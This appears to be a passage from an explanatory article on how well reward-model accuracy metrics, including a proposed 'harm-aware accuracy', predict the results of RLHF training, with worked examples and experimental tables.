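The new benchmark has the highest correlation in both columns, and its correlation is higher for PPO than for best-of-16. But the comparison includes only six reward models. A random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.37 about a quarter of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time, and statistical significance would require about 0.89. Swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking can move a correlation from 0.26 to 0.09.

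The range of scores is narrow too. Five of the six reward models have an overall accuracy between 66% and 71%, and the sixth has 55%. Ma and colleagues calculate an interval of about ±3 points around each model's accuracy in each of three subject areas, and conclude that the rankings are reliable. But several of the intervals overlap, and they don't account for the choice of reward models. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether PPO is easier or harder to predict.

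### Errors that speed up training

Accuracy penalizes every wrong ranking, but some errors don't affect policy gradient training and a few speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* explains why, using the gradient given earlier, in which the push on each response is its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

The paper's simulations use a policy with five possible responses. One is excellent, with a true reward of 1, but the policy writes it only 5% of the time. Another is mediocre, with a reward of 0.8, and the policy writes it half the time. The other three are bad, with a reward of −1 and a probability of 15% each. The table shows the push on each response with the true rewards, and with a faulty reward model that gives the mediocre response −1:

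| Response | Probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the faulty reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad response | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response gets eight times as much push as the excellent one because it is ten times as likely. The excellent response's probability falls at first, even though it has the highest reward. Soon the policy produces little except the mediocre response, and training almost stops. If the policy's responses were 98% mediocre, 1% excellent and 1% bad, the push on the excellent response would be only 0.002.

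With the faulty reward model, only the excellent response gets a positive push, so the policy moves straight towards it. The paper proves that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

The same error harms best-of-n selection. With the true rewards, best-of-16 selection from the starting policy returns the excellent response 56% of the time and the mediocre one nearly all the rest of the time, so the average reward is 0.91. The faulty reward model also selects the excellent response whenever it is among the 16 samples. When it isn't, the model doesn't distinguish mediocre responses from bad ones, so the choice between them is random and the average reward falls to 0.54. No single measure of error could correctly predict the effects on both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection.

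The paper sorts errors by their effect on policy gradient training:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| High score for a bad response | Harmful, because the policy learns to write it |
| Middling score for a bad but likely response | Harmful, because training can stall there |
| Wrong score that is below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the response is one of the best |
| Wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes | Harmless at first |
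| Low score for a mediocre but likely response | Can be beneficial |

Errors on unlikely responses may become harmful in long training runs. The paper's guarantee that these errors have little effect holds only if the responses' starting probability is below a limit, which shrinks exponentially with training time.

The proofs assume a single prompt and exact gradients. The main theorem also assumes that learning about one response does not directly affect the logit of another. In a real language model, learning to write a mediocre answer may also make a similar but better answer more likely. The paper shows that in this case a mediocre response does not necessarily block progress, and that giving it a low score can even keep the policy from ever favouring the best response. Whether a reward error helps therefore depends partly on how the policy represents its responses, which no reward model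 benchmark measures.

Stalling also occurred in real training runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When the policy received half the reward for following either instruction, it learned only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Both kinds of reward tended to work well with a different pair of instructions, which the policy was about equally likely to follow at the start.

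### Harm-aware accuracy

The same paper proposes a version of accuracy that ignores some of the harmless errors. Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

r(worse response) < the larger of r(better response) and the policy's average score for that prompt.

A wrong ranking therefore doesn't count as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average, because training won't push the policy towards it. To estimate the average, a developer samples a few responses per prompt from the policy, which takes much less compute than a training run. The researchers sampled ten per prompt.

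In the earlier five-response example, suppose the policy writes A to E equally often. The average score is then 1.5 for both Model 1 and Model 2:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong pairs forgiven | None | B and C |
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 60% | 50% |

All of Model 1's errors involve E, which scores 2.5, so they all count. Model 2 wrongly ranks C above B, but C scores only 1.0, which is below the average. In its other five errors, the worse response is D or E, and both score at least 1.5.

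Model 1 still scores better on harm-aware accuracy, although long training against it would lead the policy to E, the worst response, while long training against Model 2 would lead it to A. But the first small steps of plain gradient ascent would slightly raise the gold score with Model 1 and slightly lower it with Model 2. Which model is better depends on how long the developer trains, which neither kind of accuracy takes into account.

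Harm-aware accuracy can also overrate a reward model. If the test responses come from much weaker models than the policy, all of them may score below the policy's average. The metric would then be 100% even if the reward model ranked the responses at random.

### How well did harm-aware accuracy predict training?

The researchers tested the metric with 13 reward models and four small policies. They trained each policy three times with each reward model, using RLOO on about 10,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The gold scores came from ArmoRM, a reward model that was not one of the 13. They report that harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but that the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

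The paper's detailed results give these Spearman correlations, rounded to one decimal place:

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

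The improvement comes from the two Llama policies. For both, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy led to the largest increase in gold score. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% of the best possible increase for the 3B policy and 18% for the 1B policy. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy was slightly worse than choosing by ordinary accuracy, losing 22% of the best possible increase compared with 16%.

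For Qwen, the two metrics ranked the reward models identically. Qwen3-1.7B-Base hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so its own responses probably scored so low that few test responses fell below their average. The adjustment changed no reward model's accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write. This didn't help consistently, so errors on unlikely responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts poorly here.

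The researchers relabelled the RewardBench 2 responses with ArmoRM, so a change in the gold standard doesn't explain the weaker predictions from those prompts. For OLMo, the ranking was almost exactly backwards, although the increases in gold score ranged only from 0.21 to 0.28.

Part of the problem is that the same reward model can be excellent for one policy and disastrous for another. InternLM2-1.8B had 82.8% accuracy on the training prompts, which doesn't depend on the policy:

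| Policy | Harm-aware accuracy | Change in gold score | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.2% | +0.22 | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 85.0% | −1.95 | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 85.4% | +0.28 | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 83.2% | −0.97 | 19.1% |

(The win rates come from a GPT model that compared responses from before and after training.)

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B raised OLMo's gold score the most, but it ruined Llama-3.2-1B. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it is the same for every policy. Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy, but it differed by only 0.4 points between the two. It uses the policy's average score at the start of training and a fixed set of responses, so it can't detect a bad response that the policy learns to produce later.

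The low correlations also depend on the choice of gold model. Repeating the experiment for Llama-3.2-1B with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold model, and ArmoRM as one of the 13 reward models, raised the correlation from −0.1 to 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and from 0.4 to 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork family as the new gold model, and they led to the five highest gold scores. Without those five, the correlations are about 0.5 and 0.7, still higher than with ArmoRM as the gold model. Repeated runs also varied more in this experiment, often by more than the gap between two reward models, so the exact order of the reward models is uncertain.
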